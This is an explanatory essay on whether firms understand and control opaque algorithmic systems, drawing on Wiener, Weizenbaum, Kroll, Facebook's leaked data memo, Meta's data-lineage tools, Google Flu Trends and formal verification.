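# Do firms control and understand the opaque algorithmic systems they deploy?

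## The claim that firms do not control or understand their own systems

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human review of each one. Banks use such systems to approve loans, trading firms to buy and sell shares, retailers to set prices, and social media companies to choose which posts people see first. The deploying firm is the company that uses the system and is responsible for it, whether it wrote the software or bought it. Since at least 1960, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that people run such software without really understanding it and would struggle to stop it in time if it went wrong. More recent versions of the argument also cover whole markets and networks, where many systems respond to one another.

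A loan application shows how such a system ordinarily works. Someone asks an online lender for $8,000 and enters their income, rent and employer. The software fetches a credit record from an outside agency and converts all this information into numbers, such as the share of income that goes on debt payments and the count of recent missed payments. A formula uses those numbers to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. If the estimate is below a cut-off that the lender has chosen, the software approves the loan and sends the money, perhaps the same day. Otherwise, it refuses the application. An employee looks at the file only if another rule requires it.

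### Written rules and learned models

A person can write the formula in the middle, such as "refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income". The lender can also get the formula from data, by giving its records of past loans and their outcomes to a training procedure that searches for the formula that fits them best. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes the same distinction in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He describes an algorithm as either a direct instruction for each condition the system may meet, or an indirect instruction to learn from data and then, in effect, write its own direct instructions.

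Some tasks can be automated only by having software learn them. In The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018), a popular account of unpredictable software, the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that nobody knows how to write code that recognises a stop sign. Programming a task directly requires breaking it into steps simple enough for a machine instruction, and researchers tried for years to do this for stop signs and failed. They could instead write a general procedure that learns the task from enough examples.

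A learned formula need not be hard to read. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that training gives a lender the score

z = −3 + 4 × D + 0.5 × M

where D is the share of income going on debt and M the number of missed payments, and that the estimated chance of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with D = 0.35 and one missed payment has z = −1.1, which gives a chance of about 25%. With a cut-off of 20%, the lender refuses. Without the missed payment the figure would have been about 17%, and the loan would have gone through. No person picked the 4 or the 0.5, yet any clerk with a calculator can tell the applicant what went wrong.

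If the firm replaces that formula with a model that takes several hundred inputs and adds up the outputs of a few thousand small decision trees to get the score, it still has every number in the model, and the arithmetic is just as mechanical. But nobody can look at the model and read off "refused because of the missed payment". A University of St Andrews lecture, *What computers shouldn't do*, uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, to illustrate that a person may know how a machine works and still not know why it made a particular move.

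The Guardian's article goes further, claiming that once an algorithm is learning, nobody knows with any certainty what its rules are. That describes a system that keeps adjusting itself while in use. Many firms train a model and freeze it before deploying it, so the same application always gets the same answer. These firms have the rules, but in a form that people cannot easily read, which is a different problem from rules that keep changing.

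### How a firm ordinarily stays in charge

Before launch, the lender sets targets, such as defaults under 5% with at least half of applicants approved. It tests the model on past applications not used to train it. Once the model is live, staff monitor it. They can check approval rates daily, but defaults take longer to appear because a borrower may pay for months before stopping. The lender also sets limits that apply regardless of the model's output, such as human review of any loan above $20,000 or a cap on total daily lending. Finally, it keeps a way to switch the model off and send applications to staff. A trading firm has the same five controls, with limits on orders and holdings instead of loans, but it may have only seconds to use them.

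Some of these means of control depend on understanding more than others. Writing a good specification takes a fair grasp of what the system is for and what it might do instead. But a cap on daily lending works even if nobody at the firm can explain why the system refused any given loan, provided that someone chose the right quantity to cap.

### The argument

No single author has given the argument its standard form. Assembled from its various advocates, it runs:

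1. People in the firm cannot follow how the system's outputs arise.
2. So they cannot predict what it will do or explain what it did.
3. Well-designed parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole.
4. Failures outrun correction, or correction makes them worse.

Therefore the firm neither understands nor controls the system.

Premise 1 describes opacity, the condition in which a given person or group cannot follow how outputs arise. The "so" in premise 2 marks an inference from opacity to a failure of prediction, and that inference can fail. A lender that cannot trace one applicant's score might still forecast quite accurately what share of next year's borrowers will default, because it has watched the model score thousands of them. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll has objected to calling such systems inscrutable at all. An advocate of the argument therefore has to show separately that prediction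 fails, probably by pointing to conditions unlike those in the records.

Premise 3 would matter even if every part of a system could be fully understood. Neil Johnson, a physicist who studies extreme events in stock markets, gave The Guardian the example of a simple Facebook algorithm that recognises a face in a photograph and links two profiles. Johnson said that Facebook may know exactly what that algorithm does and still be unable to work out what billions like it do together across a population. The sociologist Charles Perrow had earlier based a theory of industrial accidents on a similar idea.

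Premise 4 covers two different problems. A failure may unfold too fast for people to stop it, or the system may be so tangled that fixing one part breaks another. However, according to the same Guardian article, software has an advantage over human staff because after one program errs, its owner can update every copy so that the error does not recur. This can prevent a second accident of the same kind, but it does little to prevent the first.

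The conclusion's claim about understanding rests mostly on the first two premises and its claim about control mostly on the last two, so a reader could accept either claim alone. The historian of science George Dyson, also in The Guardian's article, connects them by arguing that people wrongly assume that a system which follows fixed rules is predictable and that a predictable system is controllable. Even if Dyson is right, an unpredictable system may still be controllable. The lender's daily ceiling, for example, does not rely on predicting individual decisions.

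### Wiener and the problem of time

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made much of this argument before firms had modern algorithmic systems. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects the view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore stay open to human interference. Wiener granted that people could perhaps understand any machine they built "sooner or later", but argued that this might take longer than the machine needed to finish its task, even generations longer. People could then still criticize the machine in theory, but too late for the criticism to be useful.

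Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple version gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained, lost or free to move, and picks the move with the highest total. Between games, the learning version uses its record to calculate which weights would have correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "completely effective control" by their makers. One might reply that losing at checkers is only a weak form of losing control, since the programmer could turn the program off at any time and had wanted it to play well.

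Wiener had a better argument for the dangerous cases, which is that an operator with a working off switch may not learn in time that he should use it. Similarly, a patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. Wiener's business example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may be bankrupted by a stockpile of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

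The factory is hypothetical, and it fits premise 1 poorly because it need not be opaque. The owner could know every line of the program and still have given it the wrong goal and found out late. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. So premise 4 can hold where premises 1 and 2 do not, and a firm that made its models completely transparent would still have to worry about it.

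### Weizenbaum and the problem of size

Joseph Weizenbaum was the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist's conversation. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) quoted Wiener's passage on delayed comprehension and declared that the situation it described had arrived. Wiener worried about speed and learning, whereas Weizenbaum was concerned with very large programs written by people. Teams of programmers built these programs over years, and most of those programmers had left or moved to other work by the time the programs came into use. No single person or small team could then understand the programs' inner workings.

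Weizenbaum saw two consequences when no one understands a system in detail. Decisions come to rest on rules that no one knows explicitly, and those rules become immune to change because any substantial modification is likely to stop the whole system working. Weizenbaum (1975) illustrated the second effect with a portrait of the compulsive programmer, whose every attempt to improve a patched-together program makes some of its substructures collapse, since they interact almost by accident. Such programs still fully follow the laws their authors give them, a point Weizenbaum (1976) stressed in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*.

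Weizenbaum cited the operating systems of certain large computers as examples of systems that could not be changed. He said everyone disliked them and nobody could replace them. In hindsight, that looks too strong. IBM heavily revised its 1960s mainframe operating system over decades, and banks still run a descendant of it. The revisions were slow and expensive, so perhaps the weaker claim that such systems are hard to change still holds.

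Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. The book argues on moral grounds that computers should be kept out of some human affairs, and the chapter supports this by arguing that managers and physicians rely on programs whose decisions no person understands. Weizenbaum quoted a 1967 essay by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, on programs that grow by partly understood patches. Minsky wrote that the programmer of such a system loses track of the details and begins to hope that it will work instead of knowing that it will. When several people patch it independently, the reassurance that a program only does what its programmer told it to do loses its meaning, because there is no single programmer. Rosenberg (1980) reproduces the passage in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that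 Weizenbaum supervised.

Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build the chemistry program Dendral, accepted the chapter's main point but disputed what followed from it. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) conceded that programs are hard to understand and called this a great shortcoming that had not escaped notice. But he argued that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He added that a program becomes less dangerous if it can explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This reply works well for a system like Dendral, which rested on explicit chemical theory. It helps less with a program that offers no reasoning anyone could check, because even a competent manager then has little to go on except the program's past results.

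Learned models make the difficulty worse in one respect. Nobody wrote the rules inside a model of several thousand trees, so no author can be asked about them, as was possible at least in principle for each rule in Weizenbaum's patchworks.

### A strong version and a weak one

People who make the argument often switch between the strong conclusion that no firm can control such systems, however careful or rich it is, and the weak conclusion that many firms do not control them but could if they spent more, built them differently or accepted slower growth.

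The veteran programmer Ellen Ullman sounds close to the strong version in The Guardian's article. Ullman says companies such as Facebook set their algorithms off and intervene from time to time, "but they really don't control them". This is a judgement, and it leaves open what would count as control if periodic intervention does not. David Auerbach's book *Meganets* (2023) makes a related case about very large online networks. Weizenbaum, though pessimistic, ended up nearer the weak version. In a 1979 paper quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he wrote that incomprehensibility "is not a necessary property of even huge computer systems", and that the comprehensible ones are models of very robust theories. Lenders and social networks would struggle to meet that condition, because no theory of who repays debts or shares a post is nearly as firm as the chemistry behind Dendral.

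The two versions call for different evidence. A single firm that ran a large, opaque, fast-moving system for years and kept it within chosen limits would count heavily against the strong version but would be compatible with the weak one. A series of disasters would support the weak version, but it would establish the strong one only if the firms involved had taken every precaution available to them, and investigators often find that someone skipped a test or ignored an alarm. Even the weak version's claim about "many" firms needs some care, because official inquiries examine spectacular failures and not the systems that work properly.

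The two versions also imply different remedies. If the strong version is true, better testing and monitoring cannot be enough, and the remaining choices are to make systems smaller, slower or less connected, or to do without them. If only the weak version is true, the question becomes what control would cost and who should pay for it. In an intermediate version, a firm can control its own system, but no firm can control what many firms' systems do together. Johnson's remark about Facebook concerns a single company, which at least has the authority to change all of its algorithms, whereas no participant in a market has the authority to change everyone's.

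## Opacity: what is hidden, and from whom

Whether people in a firm can follow how a system produces its outputs depends a good deal on who they are. The two-input loan score in the previous section is opaque to the applicant, who never sees it, but a clerk with a calculator can follow it easily. Opacity is therefore a relation between a system and an observer, and premise 1 must specify the observer to be testable.

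The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) gave a standard definition of opacity that depends on the observer. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, he wrote about scientific simulations and called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

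The weaker kind of opacity is common. Not knowing one relevant element is enough, so nearly every large program is opaque to nearly everyone, including most of the people who work on it. This opacity may be temporary, since an engineer can remove it by spending a month reading the code. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. Humphreys points out that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another would skip as trivial. Showing that a firm's software is opaque in this sense shows little, because a car is opaque in the same sense to most of its drivers.

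Essential opacity is more worrying for a firm, because no amount of effort removes it. Humphreys thought that most simulations involve it, since their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that the lender's model has 3,000 decision trees, each of which asks six questions about an applicant, and that a clerk needs five seconds per question. Tracing one decision takes 18,000 steps, or 25 hours. This is tedious but possible, so a single decision is not essentially opaque to the clerk. A neural network (a learned model made of layers of simple connected units) might do ten billion multiplications for one output. At one multiplication a second, the clerk would have to work without stopping for more than 300 years, which is impossible in practice.

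However, the clerk who finished the 25 hours would have 18,000 correct steps and probably still not know why the lender refused the loan. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who similarly says that someone whose computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape but no way to recognise the water's turbulence or temperature in it. The clerk lacks a description of the steps at a level people can use. Humphreys's definition covers this only if such a description is one of the relevant elements. For a firm, lacking the description usually matters more than lacking the steps, since a computer can always record the steps.

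### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A firm may keep its algorithm secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it. The people affected may lack the technical skill to read it. Or a learned model's scale and form may prevent even a skilled reader with full access from understanding it. Burrell illustrated the third with a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits well. A person might explain an 8 as two loops, one on top of the other, but the network's internal units did not split the task into loops, bars or any other shapes that a person would pick out.

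Secrecy and lack of skill are mostly obstacles for outsiders, such as the applicant, a journalist or a regulator. The firm that wrote the model can inspect it and employs people who can read code. But a lender that buys its scores from a vendor may have a contract that bars it from seeing the formula. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, observe that public bodies acquired many, perhaps most, of their AI systems through arm's-length purchases from software firms. Executives who approve a system often cannot read its code. Still, the lender could have bargained for access and the executives could ask someone who understands the code, so these exceptions support at most the weak version of the argument.

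An argument about firms therefore has to rest on the scale and form of learned models, or on something outside Burrell's three sources. Burrell distinguished the difficulty of understanding learned models from the older difficulty of large teams and many interlinked modules. The older difficulty can be called organisational opacity, where each engineer knows part of a system and nobody knows the whole. Weizenbaum described it when he complained about programs whose authors had moved on, and Zerilli and colleagues mention staff turnover as one reason a full view of a commercial algorithm may be too much to expect. Organisational opacity can arise without machine learning or high speed, even when every piece of the system is ordinary code that its owner understands perfectly.

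Humphreys noticed the parallel with large scientific collaborations, in which no single member understands all of the work, but held that opacity in computation has very different sources. The difference matters for the strong version of the argument because, if the observer can be a group, organisational opacity is never essential. The engineers could in principle pool what they know. In practice, people leave, forget or never write things down. At the trading firm Knight Capital, for example, old code that staff had forgotten began sending orders.

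### Facebook's advertising data

Facebook's advertising business is the hard case. In 2021, its privacy engineers wrote a memo advising the company's leadership on new privacy laws. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, obtained the memo and published it in April 2022. It was mainly about where personal data went, and only indirectly about why a particular user saw a particular advertisement. But those decisions depend on the data, and engineers who cannot say which data went into a system cannot fully understand how it produces its outputs.

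Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm may process personal data only for purposes it has stated. Facebook therefore had to be able to promise, for example, that data collected for one purpose would not be used for its advertising. The engineers wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data" and could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They added, in a passage quoted in Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data*, that regulators expected exactly such commitments and that the risk of mistakes and misrepresentation was therefore growing.

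Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* reprints a passage in which Facebook engineers compare user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The ink is a mixture of all kinds of user data, some from Facebook itself, some from other companies, some sensitive, some European. The lake is the company's open data systems and open culture, and the ink flows everywhere in it. The engineers ask, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?"

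Carroll (2022), in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR*, explains that Facebook pooled data in shared stores so that its algorithms could find whatever patterns helped to target advertisements. From some 15,000 data points, the algorithms could infer, for instance, that a user had left their home town. Pooling made it difficult to honour even a simple request. The engineers noted that certain data from users who had opted out of a kind of advertisement still went into training the models that chose advertisements for others, though not into ranking or targeting. An efficient way to filter out those users would take "multiple years" to build.

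A company spokesperson called it "simply inaccurate to conclude" from the memo that Facebook could not comply with privacy regulations, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The objection has some merit. Engineers who want their leadership to pay for new systems have a reason to describe the old ones gloomily, and an advertising team may not know about every control elsewhere in the company. Carroll, a longstanding critic of Facebook's data practices, read the memo as flatly contradicting the company's public claims of compliance, but an internal planning document probably can't settle that legal question. The spokesperson's reply is about the law, though, and the engineers' description of the data systems could be accurate even if Facebook was breaking no rule.

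Testimony from a month before the leak supports that description. In the lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy at the centre of a scandal about the misuse of Facebook data, the court appointed an expert, Daniel Garrie, to settle a dispute about what Facebook had to disclose. Garrie asked two veteran engineers what personal data some 55 of Facebook's subsystems might hold. According to the transcript quoted by The Intercept (2022), Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any one person could answer and said it would take "a significant team effort". When Garrie insisted that someone must have a diagram, Zarashaw answered that the engineers made few such documents and that the code was often its own design document.

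Garrie also asked what was missing from the file that Facebook lets each user download as a record of their data. Zarashaw answered that finding the gaps would take even more work than creating the file had. To check whether the file was complete, Facebook would have needed a fuller list to compare it with, and it did not have one.

The Intercept concluded that the engineers had described their product as an unknowable machine. The quoted testimony supports a more modest claim, since a question that needs "a significant team effort" is hard to answer but not unanswerable. Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, responded that it was no surprise if a single engineer did not know where all user data was. This is reasonable, but a company can keep records of what no single employee knows, as a bank does with its accounts. Facebook was unusual in that it seemed to have neither a person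 who knew nor a record that anyone could look up.

The problem may have extended beyond advertising. In a later lawsuit, Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's head of security from 2021 to 2025, alleges that Meta's messaging service had no inventory of the user data it collected and could not conclusively determine where it stored that data, as CyberScoop reported. Meta denies Baig's claims, according to TechRepublic's *Former WhatsApp Security Chief Sues Meta, Citing Major Privacy Risks* (2025).

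### What Meta built to trace its data

Meta says it has since built much of the missing record of its data. Engineers first catalogued the company's tables, web endpoints and models, describing the fields in each and labelling what the fields contained. Meta (2025) reports that this took multiple years because there were millions of items. The engineers needed the catalogue before they could trace how data moved between the items, across billions of lines of code that kept changing.

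Meta's engineers illustrate the tracing with the religious views that users can enter on Facebook Dating, which the company says it will not use to personalise its other products. One tool analyses the source code without running it and maps the paths that this information could take. It also reports paths that the running software never uses, so a second tool, Privacy Probes, samples live requests and compares the data entering a system with the data leaving it. If a user enters "Atheist" and a log records the same word, Privacy Probes reports a flow with high confidence. It does the same if a user enters "Buddhist" and the word appears inside a longer record. But if a user names two religions and the log stores only the number 2, the tool finds no match and leaves the comparison to a human reviewer.

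Other tools extract the same kind of information from database queries and from the configuration files that tell a training job which tables to read. Together, these tools produce a lineage graph, a map in which each link represents a flow of data from one place to another. Jha and Aydin (2026), in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, say the graph has billions of links.

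The map does not stop a forbidden use of data. Meta built Policy Zones to do that, and Meta (2024) presents it as a replacement for scattered checks that people had to audit again whenever the code changed. Engineers label data with the purposes it may serve, and software checks each flow against the label as the code runs. At first the software only logs violations. Once engineers have dealt with these, they switch it to enforcement, and it blocks any new flow that breaks the rule. The early version used far too much computing power until engineers made it ten times more efficient. A single complex privacy requirement could still involve hundreds or thousands of people.

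Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025) describes how engineers traced the data from conversations with the company's AI glasses, and says they know exactly which systems are involved and which are not. Three and a half years earlier, Zarashaw had doubted that any single person could say this about the 55 subsystems, though a map of one product's data covers less.

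These accounts come from Meta itself, which acknowledges that certain systems still relied on the old checks in 2024 and that it was still extending the map's coverage in 2025. The probes look only at a sample of requests, so they could miss a rare flow. They also have the most trouble with transformed data, and a learned model transforms everything it takes in. The map can show that religion data was used to train a dating model, but not what the model does with it. Meta seems to have reduced its organisational opacity considerably but left its learned models about as opaque as before.

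An Austrian case may eventually provide an outside check on whether Meta can trace the personal data it holds. In December 2025 the country's Supreme Court ordered Meta to give the privacy activist Max Schrems, who had sued in 2014, all the personal data it held on him, with the source, recipients and purpose of each item. noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), a statement by the campaign group that backed the case, puts the deadline at 14 days, whereas Free Malaysia Today's *Austria rules against Meta in marathon online privacy case* (2025) quotes the court as allowing a month. According to noyb, the court rejected Meta's claims of trade secrets along with its other objections. Secrecy was therefore at least part of the dispute, and the ruling alone does not show whether Meta could trace the data. A complete answer to Schrems would be better evidence of that than any engineering blog. The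 court assessed the situation as of 2020, however, and the news site bbc.bm reported Meta as saying that the case concerns practices from over a decade ago and that it has since invested more than 8 billion euros in privacy.

On organisational opacity, this history counts against the strong version of the argument but supports the weak one. The company had let its data mix because mixing was useful, and it began to sort the data out when the law made ignorance expensive. This fits Kroll's view that firms choose inscrutability. But one of the richest companies in the world still needed years to sort out its data, and it had run the business without doing so until then.

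### Whether people are any less opaque

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that opacity is a problem specific to algorithms. They argue that human decisions are opaque too, and that critics hold software to a standard no judge or loan officer meets. They quote a researcher who says that much human decision-making rests on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so that a well-dressed young person has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. The officer will still give a respectable reason, such as low income, and may believe it, because people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

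The authors accept that neural networks are hard to inspect and support a right to an explanation, but they object to the kind of explanation regulators ask for. We accept a few sentences from a judge about the considerations that mattered, without asking for an account of the judge's brain. The authors think software should give similar reasons, and that demands to see its inner workings are often unhelpful. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this argument, which Hill sets out in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans.

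One could extend the objection beyond its original scope and apply it to control. Nobody at the head office of a bank with a hundred loan officers can read their minds or know everything they do. The bank can still limit its losses by comparing the officers' results and requiring a second signature on large loans. If so, opacity alone cannot explain why a firm loses control.

The usual reply is that software differs from staff in its speed, scale and uniformity. An officer who develops an irrational dislike of some type of applicant decides perhaps a dozen cases a day, and a colleague may notice. A model with the same fault may refuse thousands of people before anyone looks. A hundred officers also have different faults, which partly cancel out. If their errors in judging the risk of a certain type of applicant are independent, each with standard deviation s, the average error has a standard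 deviation of s/√100, a tenth of s. If one model with the same typical error replaces them, the standard deviation is s. An applicant refused by one officer can also try another branch, but the model gives the same answer at every branch.

Independence is a generous assumption, however. Officers who trained in the same bank and grew up in the same society share many prejudices. If the correlation between any two officers' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

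s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100)

and with ρ = 0.3 this comes to about 0.55s. The advantage of having a hundred people has shrunk from tenfold to less than twofold. Uniformity also has benefits. Besides correcting every copy of a model at once, the bank can submit the same application twice with one detail changed to see whether the answer changes. An officer would recognise the file.

The reply gives a good reason to worry more about opacity in software than about the same amount of opacity in people, since an unnoticed fault in software can affect far more applicants before anyone corrects it. It does not show that software is more opaque. How much more we should worry depends on how quickly the firm can find the fault, and a bank that checks its model's refusals every hour may well catch one sooner than it would have caught a prejudiced officer.

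## Understanding: predicting, explaining and testing a system

According to Premise 2, a firm that cannot follow how its system works cannot predict what the system will do or explain what it did. Understanding a system can mean predicting its next output, explaining a past output by the mechanism that produced it, or knowing what the system is for and how reliably it does that. A person can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the other two, and opacity directly rules out only explanation by mechanism.

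A competitor could send thousands of invented applications to a lender's website and train its own model on the answers. The copy might predict 98% of the lender's decisions. But the competitor would still not have seen the lender's formula, and would not know whether the lender wanted to cut defaults or win customers quickly, or whether it was succeeding.

Explanation without prediction is also possible. A tax office's program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each return and select the return for audit if the number is below 0.05. If the log shows 0.013 for a return, the contractor who maintains the program can explain exactly why the program selected it. But the contractor could not have predicted the selection, and may not know whether the office runs these audits to deter cheating or to estimate how much there is.

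Deep Blue's programmers had the remaining kind of understanding, because they knew the machine was meant to win chess games and could measure how often it did. They could not reliably predict its moves, or they would have played as well as it did, and they often could not explain a move in chess terms. Knowing how reliable a system is still lets people predict its performance over many outputs, which is often what a manager needs.

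The philosopher Marinus Ferreira thinks this can be enough. *Inscrutable processes* compares following an algorithm's guidance with following medical advice, which most patients could evaluate only after years of training. A child who avoids a hot stove because a parent said so escapes the burn just as well as one who understands heat. Ferreira assumes that the process works, and holds that we can judge this only by its outcomes. The comparison has a weak point, which Ferreira partly concedes. A patient can at least ask the doctor for reasons, and the parent knows why the stove is dangerous, but perhaps nobody knows why a learned model gives its advice, in which case the only way to judge the advice is to measure its outcomes.

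### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people who call a system incomprehensible focus too much on its mechanism. One can also understand a system by learning what its designers wanted it to do, how they pursued that goal and which alternatives they rejected. Kroll calls this intensional understanding and distinguishes it from extensional understanding, which comes from recording the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people.

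Aircraft engineering is an example of understanding through design. Engineers start from invariants, which are properties that must always hold. If moving a control must always move the matching surface on the wing, they may give that surface several actuators so that it still moves if one fails. Someone who knows this requirement understands why the extra actuators are there without tracing any signals.

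Kroll's main example of understanding a system through its outcomes is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as others. Kroll notes that this follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. In a made-up example, 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will be arrested again, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In both groups, the program flags 70% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of everyone it flags is arrested again. It therefore flags 583 people in the first group, 233 of them wrongly, which is 47% of the 500 who are not arrested again. In the second group it flags 233 people, 93 of them wrongly, which is 12% of the 800 who are not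 arrested again. The program meets the requirement, and its design documents might never mention the disparity, but anyone with the outcomes can find it without examining the program's inner workings.

Kroll concludes that inscrutability is a choice. Aviation software is complex and still comes with strong guarantees, so complexity alone can't be the obstacle. Firms can keep logs, make results reproducible and write down their assumptions. Kroll also thinks that firms already have an understanding of what a system does, because they must have had reasons for deciding it was fit for its purpose. He calls it malpractice to deploy inadequate technology and then claim that nobody could have understood it.

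However, a firm may have reasons for trusting its system and still be wrong. "Choice" here also includes going without the software. A firm that wants software to recognise stop signs must choose between a learned model that it cannot easily read and no software at all. The strong version of the argument also recommends going without, so Kroll and his opponents disagree less about such cases than they appear to. Kroll also accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically, and that how to test their internal workings is "far from settled". He therefore disputes little of premise 1 but denies that premise 2 follows from it.

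### When the tests pass and the world changes

Tests describe a system under the conditions of the test, and those conditions can change. Kroll discusses this problem as concept drift, meaning changes in the world that undermine the assumptions behind a system, and prescribes regular measurement.

Google Flu Trends is a good test of that remedy. From 2008 the service estimated current flu levels in the United States from how often people made certain searches, a week or two before official figures came out. Google's engineers tested it on data they had not used to build it and found an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In spring 2009 swine flu arrived out of season, people searched differently, and the service badly underestimated the first wave. Google revised the model, but David Lazer and three colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its later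 estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, which had begun to suggest health-related searches, were part of the cause.

Those 100 weeks support Kroll. Official figures were still being published, so anyone could compare them with the estimates. Lazer and his colleagues found that even three-week-old official figures were a better guide to current flu levels than the model. Google could have corrected the error by combining the official figures with the model's estimates. The 2009 failure is harder for Kroll to explain as a choice, because the engineers had no data on how people would search during a pandemic in the internet age and could only discover the mistake after the model had made it.

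A delay of weeks does little harm when the output is a chart, but lenders may wait much longer. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and needs eight months to see whether one month's loans are going bad, it will have made 8,000 more before it finds out. In a footnote, Kroll describes something like this on a national scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders marketed risky home loans to minorities, their risk models failed together, and poorer minority communities bore most of the foreclosures. Regular measurement would have helped only if it had picked up early signs, such as a change in who was borrowing, before borrowers defaulted. A firm that knows how reliable its system was in the past also needs to know whether present conditions still resemble those of the test, which may be much harder to find out.

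### What mathematics rules out

Two mathematical results seem to support premise 2 more firmly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it would ever send an order above $1 million. Suppose one could. For any calculation Q that sends no orders itself, we could write a program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, sends an order for $2 million. The program would send that order exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed that no general method can do that. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the method on its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the answer was "finishes"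 and stopping if the answer was "runs forever".

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs. It still allows someone to settle the question for one particular program, or to build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A firm can therefore write its software so that the question is easy. If every order has to pass through one short routine that rejects anything above $1 million, and the program has no other connection to the exchange, an engineer can confirm that no larger order gets through by reading that routine and checking the connections. This works even if the model that proposes the orders has ten billion weights. This is what Kroll means when he says that designers can sidestep the limits. The routine checks only the size of each order, so a thousand orders of $900,000 would all get through.

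The other result concerns sensitivity to initial conditions, and it applies even to rules that anyone can read. Start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with

4x(1 − x)

On average, a small error in x roughly doubles at each step. Someone who knows the starting value to ten decimal places can forecast about 33 steps before the error is as large as the number itself. Knowing it to twenty places extends the forecast only to about 66. Yet anyone with a record of the values can explain each one from the one before. Even when they can't predict the path, they can reliably forecast that x will usually spend about 20% of a long run below 0.1, and they can be certain that it will never leave the range from 0 to 1.

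A firm's program can be in this position if it reacts strongly to small differences in outside measurements, such as prices. Its owner could design around the limit by making the program react less sharply, but that would not change the programs of others that move the same prices.

### Machine-checked proofs

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and formal verification is a way to produce them. Engineers state a property of a program as a theorem and prove it, and a small proof-checking program confirms every step. Desai (2014), in *Algorithms and the Law*, says that for analysable software, computer science can guarantee that something is true "under certain circumstances". Desai also asks what to do about search engines, spam filters and social media feeds that are already in use and that nobody designed for evaluation.

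Time used to be a large part of the difficulty of formal verification. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proofs historically took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of ready-made code that other programs use).

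The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. It turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

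Testing could not establish the same thing, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 different inputs under 64 MB. During the work, the team found bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

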